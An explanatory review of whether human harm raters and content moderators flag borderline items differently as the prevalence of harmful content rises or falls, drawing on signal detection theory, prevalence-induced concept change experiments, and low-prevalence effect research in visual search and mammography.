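# Do Harm Raters Shift Their Threshold as Harmful Content Becomes More or Less Common?

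## What it means for a rater's threshold to shift

Harm rating means reading a piece of content, such as a social media post, a request to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply, and deciding whether it is harmful by some standard. Platforms rely on these decisions when they remove posts. AI developers use them to train models and the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and to count how often attacks on a model succeed. All these uses assume that a rater who flags an item today would also flag it next month. Laboratory psychology gives some reason to doubt this, because when people make a long series of yes-or-no judgments, their answers to borderline cases depend partly on how common the clear "yes" cases have been. As clear cases become rarer, people in some experiments answer "yes" to more of the borderline cases, while people in others answer "yes" to fewer.

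### Raters and their queues

Many raters are contractors. Meta has long paid people from firms such as Accenture to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Each picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of replies. They are instructed to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns. Other raters work in red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its harmful outputs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes these annotators as judging whether an output is harmful and how severe the harm is.

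On any large platform, frontline reviewers and machine learning models make the vast majority of moderation decisions. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small content-labelling model, notes that these reviewers have little discretion. Policy teams write black-and-white rules so that different reviewers will reach the same verdict. In effect, they are trying to fix the rater's threshold, which is how harmful an item must seem before the rater flags it. But no set of rules covers every case, and raters have to decide the rest themselves.

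A queue is the series of items that one rater judges, in order. On a large platform, software sets that order. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a system that ranks waiting posts by predicted views, predicted severity and review time, and gives the top one to the next free reviewer with the right skills. The reviewer keeps the post, removes it, transfers it to another queue or puts it back. Because software selects the posts that reach the reviewer, the selection rule strongly affects the queue's prevalence, which is the share of its items that are harmful by a fixed standard.

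The share of unsafe posts can vary greatly with how the posts are selected. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled four sets of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They judged unsafe 2.7% of randomly chosen posts, 83.7% of posts that already carried a label from Bluesky's moderation service, 34.6% of unlabelled posts that closely resembled those, and none of the posts from verified organisations.

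Prevalence also changes while a rater is at work, for instance because the model under test becomes safer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave the same 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and labelled the replies with a language model whose labels they had checked against those of two people. The worst model's replies were harmful 6.2% of the time and the best model's 1.5%, so a rater who moved from the first to the second would see a harmful reply about a quarter as often. A rater who moved from prompts to replies would see a much steeper drop, from 53% labelled malicious to 3.66% labelled harmful.

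Filters that catch blatant harm lower the prevalence of harm in what human raters see, while filters that discard obviously harmless items raise it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes workflows in which language models handle the easy cases and people keep the ones that need subjective judgment. Meta (2026) plans to have AI systems find and remove more of the severe violations on its apps, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI already did half of the company's content review. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), which describes a trial of a language model for choosing what human raters see, found that roughly 90% of the user reports in one Google queue concerned content that broke no rule. If such a filter dropped half of the harmless reports and none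 of the harmful ones, prevalence in the human queue would rise from about 10% to about 18%.

Attack campaigns change prevalence more abruptly. A red team that finds a way past a model's safeguards may run hundreds of variants of the attack, filling a queue with harmful output when it had almost none the week before. Prevalence falls again once the developer fixes the vulnerability.

### Signal detection theory

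Psychologists analyse yes-or-no judgments like these with signal detection theory. It assumes that each item gives the rater an impression of how harmful it is, which can be written as a number x on a single scale. These impressions are noisy, because the same post may seem worse on one reading than on another and because harmless items differ among themselves (a joke about murder will seem worse than a cake recipe).

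In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions that harmless items produce form a bell curve, and those that harmful items produce form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The rater makes errors because the two curves overlap. If the harmless curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the centre of the harmful curve is at d′ (read "d-prime"). This distance is the rater's sensitivity, which is how well the rater tells harmful items from harmless ones, wherever the threshold lies. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the rater is guessing.

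The rater now picks a threshold and flags every item whose impression exceeds it. A harmful item above the threshold is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A harmless item above the threshold is a false alarm. If Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then for a threshold at x

hit rate = Φ(d′ − x)

false alarm rate = Φ(−x)

With sensitivity (d′) fixed, lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and raising it reduces both. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, explain that the material and the observer's abilities limit sensitivity, while the observer largely controls the threshold.

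Where should a rater set it? That depends on the goal. Take a rater who wants as many correct answers as possible and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, in a queue with prevalence p. The share of correct answers is

p · Φ(d′ − x) + (1 − p) · Φ(x)

Moving the threshold slightly to the right loses some hits, in proportion to p · φ(x − d′), and avoids some false alarms, in proportion to (1 − p) · φ(x), where φ is the height of the bell curve. At the best threshold the loss and the gain are equal, so

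φ(x − d′) / φ(x) = (1 − p) / p

For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio on the left is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

x* = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second is a correction for prevalence, which is zero when half the items are harmful and grows as harm becomes rare. (Maniscalco and colleagues measure the threshold from the midpoint, so their version of the formula has only the second term.)

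With d′ = 2 and a prevalence of 50%, the threshold x* is 1, the rater's hit rate is 84%, and the false alarm rate is 16%. At a prevalence of 5%, the correction is ln(19)/2, or 1.47, which moves x* to 2.47. The false alarm rate falls below 1%, but the hit rate falls to 32%. A rater who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore accept missing about two thirds of the harmful items, because 950 of every 1,000 items are now harmless. With the threshold still at 1, the rater would wrongly flag about 151 harmless items and catch 42 of the 50 harmful ones. At 2.47, the rater wrongly flags 6 and catches 16. Accuracy rises from 84% to 96%, but a rater who flagged nothing would score 95%, which suggests that accuracy is a poor measure when harm is this rare.

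Maniscalco and colleagues argue that a threshold is optimal only for a stated goal. If missing a harmful item were nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 5% prevalence would be back at 1. Even when accuracy is the goal, people don't follow the formula exactly. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, note that people's thresholds often move less than they should when the two kinds of item stop being equally common.

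### Flag rate, sensitivity and threshold

A rater's flag rate, the share of items they flag, is the easiest number to collect, but it can fall without any change in the threshold. The table's first row shows a rater with d′ = 2 and a threshold of 1 in a queue where half the items are harmful, and each later row changes one thing.

| What changes | Prevalence | d′ | Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flag rate |
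|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 50% | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| Harm becomes rare | 5% | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 19% |
| Sensitivity falls | 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% | 33% |
| The rater raises the threshold | 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 38% |

When harm becomes rare, the flag rate drops from 50% to 19% even though the rater treats every item as before. It stays above 5% because most of what the rater now flags is harmless. A fall in sensitivity might come from fatigue, or from a filter that has removed the blatant cases and left harmful items that look more like the harmless ones. It lowers the hit rate but leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged. The rater's standard changes only in the last row, where both rates fall.

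Psychologists usually report the threshold as a "criterion", c, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. In both of the last two rows c is 0.5, even though the rater with the lower sensitivity still flags everything that seems worse than 1. A value of c therefore means little without its d′. This is a small problem for laboratory work on prevalence. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that d′ stayed largely unchanged while c moved, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the same pattern as a consistent finding in studies of visual search. But d′ may not stay constant in a harm queue behind a filter that keeps changing.

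### Measuring a shift without an answer key

Calculating hit rates and false alarm rates requires knowing which items are really harmful. An experimenter who shows people coloured dots can define which ones count as blue, but harm has no agreed true answer of that kind. The two people who checked the labels for Mishra and colleagues read the same 1,050 pairs of prompt and reply. One marked 161 of them harmful and the other marked 103. They agreed on 92.6% of the pairs, but most of the pairs were harmless to both. The figures imply that both marked 93 of the 171 pairs that at least one of them marked harmful. The second rater may have had a higher threshold or a different idea of harm, and without an agreed answer nobody can say which of them made the errors.

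This kind of disagreement is most common near the line between safe and harmful. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a set of prompts chosen as borderline, drawing on cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. When annotators labelled 225 of the prompts again, 27.5% switched between safe and harmful. Agreement was highest on clearly safe and clearly harmful prompts.

Even a written standard reflects someone's choice. The annotation rule in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) counts steps given in response to a request about weapons or hacking as harmful even if they would not work, but counts fake news only if it could plausibly do damage. How the rule was applied also depended on what the annotator could verify. Wording can also affect ratings, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports harm ratings 100 points apart for prompts that meant the same thing.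 If a team treats its raters' majority vote as the truth, that vote may shift too, because raters who all work through the same queue may change their thresholds together.

Without an answer key, one can still measure whether a rater treats the same item differently at different times. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) did this by comparing how often people said "yes" to a given stimulus early and late in a session, and then comparing the result with that of a group for whom prevalence stayed constant. The second group controls for changes due to practice and tiredness.

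Borderline items reveal a shift in a rater's threshold. Suppose a rater's impressions of a post's harmfulness average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 across readings. With a threshold of 1, the rater flags the post half the time. If the threshold rises to 1.5, the rater flags it 31% of the time, and if it drops to 0.5, 69%. The rater flags a blatant item with an average of 4 more than 99% of the time at all three thresholds, so a test made up of clear cases would miss the change. Probe items, which are fixed borderline items repeated at intervals without feedback, are meant to detect it. Probe items alone cannot show whether the rater's standard has moved or the item merely looks worse beside milder items.

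### Two predictions for a queue in which harm becomes rare

Suppose prevalence falls from 50% to 5% while the written policy stays the same. Lyu and colleagues contrast two findings that lead to opposite expectations about the borderline items.

The first is prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category when its clear instances become rare. Levari and colleagues named the effect after finding it with coloured dots and later with research proposals. On this view, the rater's threshold drops, and the rater flags posts that would previously have passed. The second is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in luggage, when targets are rare. The evidence for it comes mainly from visual search. On this view, the threshold rises, as x* does, but whether that is right for safety work depends on how harmful a miss is.

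Even moderate shifts in the threshold have a large effect on what a rater flags. In a queue where 5% of items are harmful, a rater whose threshold drops to 0.5 flags the borderline post 69% of the time and flags 34% of the whole queue. If the threshold rises to 2.47, those figures are 7% and 2%.

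## The view that people widen the category when harm becomes rare

Levari and colleagues propose that some concepts expand over time because people judge a thing partly by comparing it with whatever surrounds it or came just before it. In 1960, for example, Webster's dictionary defined aggression as an unprovoked attack or invasion, and today some people also apply the word to a lack of eye contact. Once attacks and invasions are rare, most behaviour people see is milder than it used to be, so a cutting remark stands out more. People who start to count such remarks as aggression may then miss the decline and conclude that aggression is as common as ever.

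This flexibility is often useful. A shopper who can't find yellow bananas should accept speckled ones as ripe. But a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen, and Levari and colleagues say that concepts such as felonies, field goals and tumours should stay fixed. The definition of harm in a written policy should stay fixed too. Levari and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to hold a concept constant because the brain values most things by comparison, so the need to do it may be fairly recent in evolutionary terms.

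If this view is right, raters will lower their thresholds as harm becomes rare, even though raising them would be better for accuracy. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) similarly notes that formal models of categorisation that minimise errors tend to favour whichever category has become common. So if people lean toward the rare category, they aren't simply favouring the more likely answer.

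### The seven studies

Levari and colleagues tested the idea on Harvard students, always with a comparison group for whom prevalence stayed the same.

| Study | Question | Participants | Trials | Prevalence, start to end | What the study added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% | The basic test |
| 2 | Is this dot blue? | 39 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% | A warning |
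| 3 | Is this dot blue? | 91 | 800 | 50% to 6% | Instruction and payment to stay consistent |
| 4 | Is this dot blue? | 37 | 800 | 50% to 6% | An abrupt drop |
| 5 | Is this dot blue? | 22 | 1,000 | 6% to 50% | A rise instead of a fall |
| 6 | Is this person a threat? | 48 | 800 | 50% to 6% | Faces |
| 7 | Should this experiment go ahead? | 84 | 240 | 33% to 4% | Written proposals |

In Study 1, each dot appeared for half a second, and the participant then pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. The experimenters split this range in the middle and defined prevalence as the share of dots from the blue half, so it did not depend on anyone's answers. Prevalence stayed at 50% for the stable group. For the other group, it was 50% for the first 200 dots, then 40%, 28% and 16% for 50 dots each, and 6% for the remaining 650. Those last 650 dots would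 have included about 39 from the blue half, compared with about 325 for the stable group.

The stable group was as likely to call a given dot blue in the last 200 trials as in the first 200, while the other group became more likely to do so. In later dot studies, Levari and colleagues found the change in the middle of the scale, among the dots hardest to classify.

They fitted a regression that predicts each answer from the dot's colour, the trial number and the participant's group, and tested whether the three interact. They did not calculate d′ or c, because nobody can say which dots really are blue. The coefficient for the three-way interaction (12.50 in Study 1) is strong evidence that the groups diverged, but it doesn't measure how far anyone's threshold moved. In a model of this kind, if the response curve shifted sideways without changing shape, only the interaction between group and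 trial number would reflect it, because the three-way term measures a change in the curve's steepness. The coefficients are best used for rough comparisons between conditions within one study.

In Study 2, the shift appeared even though the experimenters had told the decreasing group that blue dots would become less common.

Study 3 tested whether people could resist the shift if they tried. One group with falling prevalence got the ordinary instructions. The experimenters asked a second group to do their best to give a dot the same answer if they saw it again, and asked the same of a third group while offering a $10 bonus to the five most consistent participants. All three groups shifted. The coefficient was 21.98 with ordinary instructions, 27.84 with the request alone and 15.34 with the request and the bonus. The request and bonus together therefore shrank the effect by about 30%, while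 the request alone did not shrink it.

These figures are in the supplement, and the article reports only that the effect persisted. They matter for harm rating because many employers do little more than ask their raters to be consistent. A small chance of $10 is a weak incentive, and a contract that depended on consistency might reduce the effect more.

In Study 4, prevalence fell from 50% to 6% in a single step for some participants. They shifted about as much as those who saw a gradual decline (15.26 versus 15.92, a difference easily explained by chance). The abrupt drop resembles what happens to a queue when a developer fixes a vulnerability or switches on a new filter.

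Study 5 increased the share of blue dots instead of reducing it. As the share rose from 6% to 50%, participants called fewer of the mid-scale dots blue. If harm raters behave the same way, they will raise their thresholds during an attack campaign and pass more borderline items when harmful ones are most common.

### Faces and research proposals

In Study 6, Levari and colleagues tested judgments of how threatening a face is, which, unlike a dot's colour, has no physical measure. They took computer-generated faces that people in earlier research had rated as most and least threatening, and blended them into a series of 60. They used the same schedule as for the dots. As faces from the threatening half became rare, participants called more of the other faces threats.

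Study 7 is the closest to harm rating, because participants read short texts and decided whether to allow what the texts described. Levari and colleagues wrote 381 proposals for experiments on human volunteers, averaging 25 words. They paid 361 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to each rate some of the proposals from 1 (the experiment should definitely not go ahead) to 7 (it definitely should). They called a proposal's mean rating its "objective ethicality", though they acknowledged that such ratings are inherently subjective. They classed proposals with a mean rating above 6 as ethical, those above 4 and up to 6 as ambiguous, and the rest as unethical. From each category, they kept the proposals whose ratings varied least between raters, for a total of 273.

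In one of the ethical proposals, participants list the cities they would most like to visit and write about what they would do there. In an ambiguous one, researchers give participants a plant, describe it as a natural remedy for itching, and record how they react when it makes them itch. In an unethical one, participants lick a frozen piece of human faeces, and researchers measure how much mouthwash they use afterwards.

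The 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals, with no time limit. In the stable group, each category made up a third of the proposals. In the other group, unethical proposals made up 33.3% of the first 96, then 25%, 16.6% and 8.3% of the next three sets of 24, and 4.12% (about three proposals) of the last 72. The stable group was as likely to reject an ambiguous proposal in the last 48 trials as in the first 48, but the other group became more likely to.

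Judged by the Mechanical Turk ratings, the students' extra rejections were false alarms. The ambiguous category lies above the midpoint of the scale, so the average rater leaned toward letting these experiments go ahead. This standard is open to the same objection as a majority vote among harm raters, since the Mechanical Turk raters also judged each proposal alongside other proposals. But the ratings serve only to rank the proposals, and both groups judged proposals from the same list, so a biased scale could not by itself have produced the difference between the groups.

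A bigger obstacle to applying the result to harm rating is that Levari and colleagues kept the proposals on which raters agreed most, whereas raters often disagree about borderline content in a harm queue. It also seems that no student saw the same proposal twice, because the decreasing schedule calls for 47 unethical proposals and the other 193 trials exactly match the 113 ethical and 80 ambiguous proposals available. If so, Study 7 shows that people came to treat similar proposals differently, while the dot studies, which drew on only 100 colours, show that people changed their answers to the same dot.

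### How large the shift is, and who shows it

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) repeated the dot task and the ethics task with 60 people aged 18 to 35 and 60 people aged 60 or over. One of their examples is a dot a third of the way from purple to blue. In the decreasing group, the share of younger adults who called it blue rose from 19% in the first 200 trials to 73% in the last 200. Among older adults, it rose from 30% to 58%. If each group is treated as a single rater in the signal detection model, the younger group's threshold fell by about 1.5 standard deviations and the older group's by about 0.7.

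The shift was smaller on the ethics task. When a proposal was rated about a third of the way up the scale, 33% of the younger adults rejected it early in the session and 50% rejected it late, which corresponds to a drop in the threshold of about 0.4. The older adults' shift was not statistically significant.

Devine and colleagues call these examples anecdotal, but even a 0.4 drop in a rater's threshold would matter in a harm queue. When the prevalence of harm falls from 50% to 5%, a rater with d′ = 2 and a fixed threshold of 1 goes from flagging 50% of the queue to 19%. If the threshold also fell to 0.6, the rater would flag 31%, and a manager watching the flag rate would miss more than a third of the decline that a fixed threshold would have shown.

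On the dot task, older people had a stronger tendency to repeat their earlier answers, which may explain why they shifted less. They also took 2.4 seconds longer per proposal. Devine and colleagues note that the smallest effects in the original studies came from the ethics task, where about five seconds passed between items, compared with less than a second for dots. If time between items weakens the effect, a rater who spends several minutes on a long chatbot conversation may shift less than one who clears a short post every few seconds. But Devine and colleagues couldn't tell whether the older adults were slower because of their age or because they were taking more care, and only the latter would suggest that effort protects against the shift.

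### The replication record

The younger adults in that experiment showed the effect on both tasks, but Levari co-authored the study. Mühlbauer, who was not part of the original team, replicated the colour shift in two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* and found that two older theories of how people set category boundaries could predict its size and time course.

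There has also been a failed replication. In a March 2026 comment on *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page where the open-science network FORRT invites replications of the original paper, Lukas Röseler reported reproducing the results of Study 1 without difficulty, but added that a student Röseler supervised had failed to replicate the study with online participants. Röseler was looking for partners for further attempts. The comment gives no sample size or design, so the failure is weak evidence so far, but it is a reason for some caution about raters who work remotely.

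The main independent test with written material comes from Leipzig. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) used the schedule of Study 7 and asked 138 students whether each of 240 short statements described part of a mental illness. The statements, which 1,031 members of the German public had rated beforehand, ranged from a person who smacks their lips while eating to one who can't tell whether things are real or imagined. As clear cases became rare, the students counted more of the remaining statements as illness. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.02), and the researchers estimated that the experiment had about a 65% chance of detecting it. They describe the study as exploratory and ask for larger replications. The positive evidence for judgments of text therefore consists of Study 7, the results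 for younger adults in Devine and colleagues' study, and this result.

The evidence on faces is mixed. *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes in the prevalence of anger* (McDonagh and Sweeny, 2025) reports three experiments in which 328 students judged whether faces were angry or happy. Angry faces made up either 75% or 25% of the trials. Overall, the students' readiness to answer "angry" did not depend on how common anger was, even when the experimenters told them the percentages. In the first experiment, those who began with the angrier block became less inclined to answer "angry" once anger was rare, the reverse of what Levari and colleagues would predict. However, this was not a replication of Study 6. The faces appeared for only a tenth of a second, often in groups of four, and anger never became as rare as 6%. In 2024, Clearer Thinking, a group that reruns published experiments,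 also failed to replicate a version of the effect with images of women's bodies, probably because the design seldom showed the images most likely to produce a shift.

### From a laboratory session to a rater's queue

At about five seconds per proposal, the students in Study 7 spent roughly 20 minutes judging, and nearly all of the fall in prevalence happened within about six of those minutes. A harm queue may take weeks to change as much, with nights and weekends in between. Albrecht and Spektor point out that it is still unclear whether the shift is a lasting change in the category or a passing response to recent items. If it is passing, it may wear off overnight, and only changes in prevalence within a working day would matter.

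The people in these studies were also new to the task. All seven original samples consisted of students, with mean ages between 18 and 23, whereas many harm raters have done the job for months. Speerforck and colleagues excluded students of medicine and psychology to avoid professional bias, and they say they don't know whether clinicians would show the same effect, a doubt that also applies to trained moderators.

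A moderator also has a written policy. Levari and colleagues gave their participants no rule for where blue begins and no code of research ethics, and even the Study 3 participants who tried to be consistent had to remember the boundary themselves. A policy with good examples could well prevent the shift in the cases it covers. It would help less with the cases it leaves open, which include many borderline items.

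Participants could answer only yes or no, and none of the seven studies asked them for a reason. Someone who rejected the itching plant late in the session may have come to see it as worse, or may have seen it just as before but become more willing to press "reject". Many harm raters, by contrast, have to score severity or name the rule a post breaks, so they need some justification for each extra flag.

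The participants also received no feedback on whether their answers were right, and this may be the most important difference. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Patrick Cox (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 80% or 20% of the displays. When the T was rare, participants made more false alarms if they got no feedback and more misses if they got feedback after every trial.

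## The view that people miss more harm when it becomes rare

Research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other things, such as a gun in a suitcase or a tumour in an X-ray, leads to the opposite prediction. In an early experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota describe this result in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) and list later experiments that found the same effect with driving hazards, luggage, mammograms and skin lesions.

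When targets become common, people's thresholds drop. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, reported that people searching simulated luggage made more false alarms when 98% of the bags contained a target. They then made prevalence rise and fall smoothly over 1,000 trials. Participants' thresholds dropped as targets became more common and rose as they became rarer, while d′ stayed the same. The two views therefore also differ on attack campaigns. If harm raters behave like these searchers, they will flag more borderline items when harmful ones become common, whereas Levari and colleagues' Study 5 suggests they will flag fewer.

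People also miss a particular kind of target more often when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In a harm queue, one kind of harm, such as instructions for making a weapon, can become extremely rare even if overall prevalence stays the same.

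### Cancers missed in the clinic

The best evidence from people doing their real jobs is a study of breast cancer screening by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session at 50% prevalence.

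The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false positive rate was lower in the clinic (20% versus 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. They add that a cleaner comparison is impractical because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms.

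A raised threshold also seems to explain only part of the difference. If the signal detection model treats each setting as a single rater, the clinic had a threshold of about 0.84 and a d′ of 1.4, while the laboratory had a threshold of about 0.61 and a d′ of 1.8. With the clinic's threshold and the laboratory's d′, radiologists would have missed only about 17% of cancers. These figures are rough because they rest on 50 cancers and combine radiologists who may have had different thresholds. But they suggest that the radiologists in the clinic also got less information from each image, perhaps because they searched it less thoroughly.

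Some experiments have found no low-prevalence effect, or even the reverse. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, and suggested that their task may have been too easy. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Hip fracture or not?*, reported a reversed effect among non-experts who judged whether images showed hip fractures.

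Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses are motor errors. People get used to pressing the "absent" key quickly, press it again when a target appears, and realize their mistake at once. If so, letting people correct their answers would prevent many of the misses. But Caruso and colleagues cite a reply by Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), who found that people still often missed some types of rare target when they could correct their answers. Slowing people down has not reliably helped either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forced delays and having people search in pairs. The only one that improved detection was adding short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

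### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert explain the effect with two thresholds, which Wolfe (2021) describes as part of a broader model of search in *Guided Search 6.0*. In this model, a person's attention moves rapidly from item to item. The person compares each item with a memory of the target, and evidence builds up until they can accept or reject it. The first threshold is how much evidence they need to call an item a target. A separate signal grows as the search goes on, and when it reaches the second threshold, the quitting threshold, they give up and answer "absent".

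When targets are rare, people demand more evidence for each item and also give up sooner. In Wolfe and Van Wert's second experiment, the time people took to answer "absent" varied with prevalence, while the time they took to find a target did not. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects per display as prevalence falls, which also suggests that they give up sooner.

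Researchers still disagree about the quitting threshold. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it as the explanation when people search displays that change as they watch. Where people look also matters. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced misses by mixing in extra trials with known targets and feedback. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at items that resembled the targets in the extra trials, but inspected no more items than before and kept the same decision threshold.

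A rater who reads one short post takes in the whole text unless they skim, so only the first threshold matters. A rater who reviews a long chatbot transcript has to find the harmful passage before judging it, so both thresholds apply.

Suppose one message in a 40-message conversation is harmful and is equally likely to be any of the 40. A rater who flags 84% of the harmful messages they read will catch it 84% of the time if they read the whole conversation, but only 63% of the time if they stop after 30 messages. Stopping early also leads to fewer false alarms, because the rater reads fewer harmless messages that they could flag by mistake. Someone who sees only the flags could therefore mistake stopping early for a raised threshold. The time raters spend on transcripts they mark as harmless helps distinguish the two. If that time falls as harm becomes rarer, raters are probably stopping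 sooner, and a clearer definition of harm won't help with messages they never read.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets were rare (1% to 30% of trials) with their performance when targets appeared about half the time. The average shift in the threshold was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46), where a negative value means the threshold was higher when targets were rare. Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37).

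A Hedges' g of 1.80 is a very large effect by the usual standards of psychology. Hedges' g divides the average shift by how much participants differ from one another, so a g of 1.80 does not mean that thresholds moved by 1.80 on the scale of harmfulness. If participants' thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, it would correspond to a shift of 0.54.

The effect varied widely in size between studies, but its direction was fairly consistent. Caruso and colleagues expect about 95% of future experiments to give an effect size (g) between −3.50 and −0.10. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, who were radiologists or airport security officers, so months of experience may not protect a harm rater from the effect. The shift was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial.

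Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts (p = 0.013), which is a sign of publication bias because small studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a more likely cause, and they argue that unpublished null results could not plausibly cancel out such a large effect. Their argument is a good defence of the effect's direction, but the true average could still be well below 1.80.

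The meta-analysis also leaves out more than half of the about 140 effects that met its criteria, because Caruso and colleagues could not get the necessary data. In the experiments they did include, participants searched medical images, luggage, objects, shapes or letters, and none judged written content.

The result is also hard to apply to a queue where harm is already rare. In most of the low-prevalence conditions, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and the comparison was always with a prevalence near 50%. The shift grew by about 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. At that rate, the drop from 6.2% to 1.5% harmful replies between the worst and best models that Mishra and colleagues tested would produce a g of only about 0.25. But under the formula for the accuracy-maximising threshold, that drop should shift the threshold half as much as a drop from 50% to 5%.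 The baggage game, in which players did far worse on items with a prevalence below 0.15% than on those above 1%, also suggests that small differences matter when prevalence is very low.

### Blood cells

Rating a short text is more like classifying a single image than searching a suitcase. Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues tested this kind of judgment with images of white blood cells. Participants saw one cell at a time and decided whether it was a "blast" cell, an abnormal cell associated with acute leukaemia. Three specialists had supplied the correct answers.

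Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in Study 1 of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. The 96 students who took part first practised with feedback after every answer. In the main task they got no feedback, but the experimenters told them before each block what proportion of the cells would be blasts. One group of 39 saw blocks with 25%, 50% and 75% blasts. The other 57 saw two blocks at 50%, then twelve at either 10% or 90%.

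*Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making* (Trueblood, 2019) showed that students in both groups missed more blast cells when these cells were rarer, and made more false alarms when the cells were more common. At 10% prevalence, the students missed 51.1% of the blast cells. The paper also showed that their threshold had shifted while their sensitivity had not changed.

People can therefore show the low-prevalence effect without getting feedback in the main task and without having to search for anything. Knowing the prevalence may be enough to produce it, although a warning did not prevent the opposite shift in Levari and colleagues' Study 2. That warning gave no exact proportion, and nobody had taught the participants which colors counted as blue. A harm rater who has trained on items with agreed answers, and who knows that nearly everything in the queue is harmless, may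 be more like Trueblood's students than Levari's participants.

Signal detection theory can't show whether the students saw the cells differently or became more willing to answer "normal". To separate these, *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (Trueblood et al., 2021) used a model in which evidence accumulates from a starting point until it reaches the boundary for one of the two answers. Someone who expects normal cells may start closer to the "normal" boundary before the image appears, or may read the image itself as more normal. The students mainly showed a bias in the starting point, while 19 medical laboratory professionals mainly showed a bias in how they read the image. However, the professionals saw only blocks with 50% and 90% blasts, so the result does not show how experts behave when blasts are rare.

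In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) reduced the prevalence of blast cells from 50% to 20% without telling participants. With feedback, both novices and medical professionals raised their thresholds, but the professionals raised theirs less. The professionals who began without feedback already had a raised threshold at 50% prevalence, which they may have brought from clinical work where blasts are rare. Similarly, a rater who moves from a queue with few attacks to one with many may at first let too many through.

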